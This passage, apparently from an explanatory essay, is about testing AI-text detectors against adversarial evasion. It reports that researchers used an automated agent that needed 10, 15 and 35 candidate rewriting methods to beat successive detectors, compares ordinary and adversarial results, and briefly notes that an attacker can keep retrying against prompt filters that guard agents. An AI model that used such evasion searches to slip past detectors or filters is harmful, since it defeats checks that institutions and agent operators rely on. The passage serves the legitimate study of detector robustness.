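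The two detectors faced different tests, however. The attack on the ordinary detector was designed for its current version, while the attack on the adaptive detector was designed for its previous version, and the detector had since learned from unlabelled text produced by that attack. The agent could also beat the adaptive detector when that detector was kept fixed. The 99% therefore shows the advantage of updating the detector after the attack has been designed.

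### Measuring the cost of evasion

A defender can reply that a good detector only has to make evasion more trouble than it is worth. Ren and colleagues' results give this some support. The agent needed 10 candidate methods to get past Pangram in the first round, 15 to beat the retrained detector in the second and 35 in the last. The researchers also had to change how they directed the agent, because approaches that had worked in earlier rounds stopped working.

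These three numbers are weak evidence of a trend because the first target was a large commercial detector and the others were small research models. Even 35 candidates is not many for an automated search. The agent tried each candidate on 15 abstracts, so the last round needed roughly 525 rewritten abstracts.

The evader also needs to run the search only once. Ren and colleagues applied each successful method to 10,000 abstracts, about 20 for every abstract used in the last search. A student working alone might not bother with the search, but a company selling a rewriting service can spread its cost over all its customers until the detector's maker responds. A measure of the effort needed to evade a detector should therefore include how long a successful method keeps working, as well as how many attempts it took to find.

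Rewriting a text to evade a detector can also make it less fluent, even when the detector passes it. Masrour and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose the more fluent of two versions of a text, one of them rewritten by a commercial or research tool. It chose the rewritten version 26% of the time for the best tools and under 3% for the worst.

The effort needed to fool a detector could be a useful measure if testers ran the same agent, with the same access and budget, against each version of the detector. They could repeat the search several times and report how many attempts it took and how good the resulting texts were. A rise from 10 attempts to 1,000 would be progress even if every search still succeeded. The number of attempts would also depend on the agent, so testers would have to repeat the measurement as agents improve.

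### Why natural and adversarial results differ

A new LLM's texts vary for reasons mostly unrelated to any particular detector. A test on a random sample of them estimates how many the detector will miss in ordinary use. An evader looks for the texts the detector misses, however rare they are. Good results on new LLMs therefore don't rule out easy evasion. Pangram's 27%, for example, came from an LLM whose ordinary abstracts it nearly always caught.

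Robustness to an attack doesn't guarantee good results on ordinary new material. Zhao and colleagues' detectors usually got better at handling an unseen paraphraser but worse at classifying unaltered text by another LLM. Adversarial tests also tend to focus on AI-written text, since few people try to make their own writing look like AI, so they wouldn't show whether a detector wrongly flags more human essays each year as writing changes.

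To combine the two kinds of result, a user needs to know what share of people submitting AI text try to evade the detector. Suppose Pangram catches 96% of ordinary AI abstracts and 27% of those written using an evasive method. If 5% of the people submitting AI abstracts use that method, Pangram catches about 93% overall. If half do, it catches about 62%. Neither test measures that share, which could rise once a method becomes widely known.

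Even the combined figure can be misleading for a prompt filter, because an attacker who wants to take control of an agent may need only one prompt to get through and can keep trying after each failure. The number of attempts the system allows before blocking the attacker then matters as much as the filter's recall.

The two kinds of shift can also occur together. Ren and colleagues' small detectors already had low recall on text by GPT 5.5 because they had not trained on that LLM, and rewriting the text with an evasive method lowered recall further.
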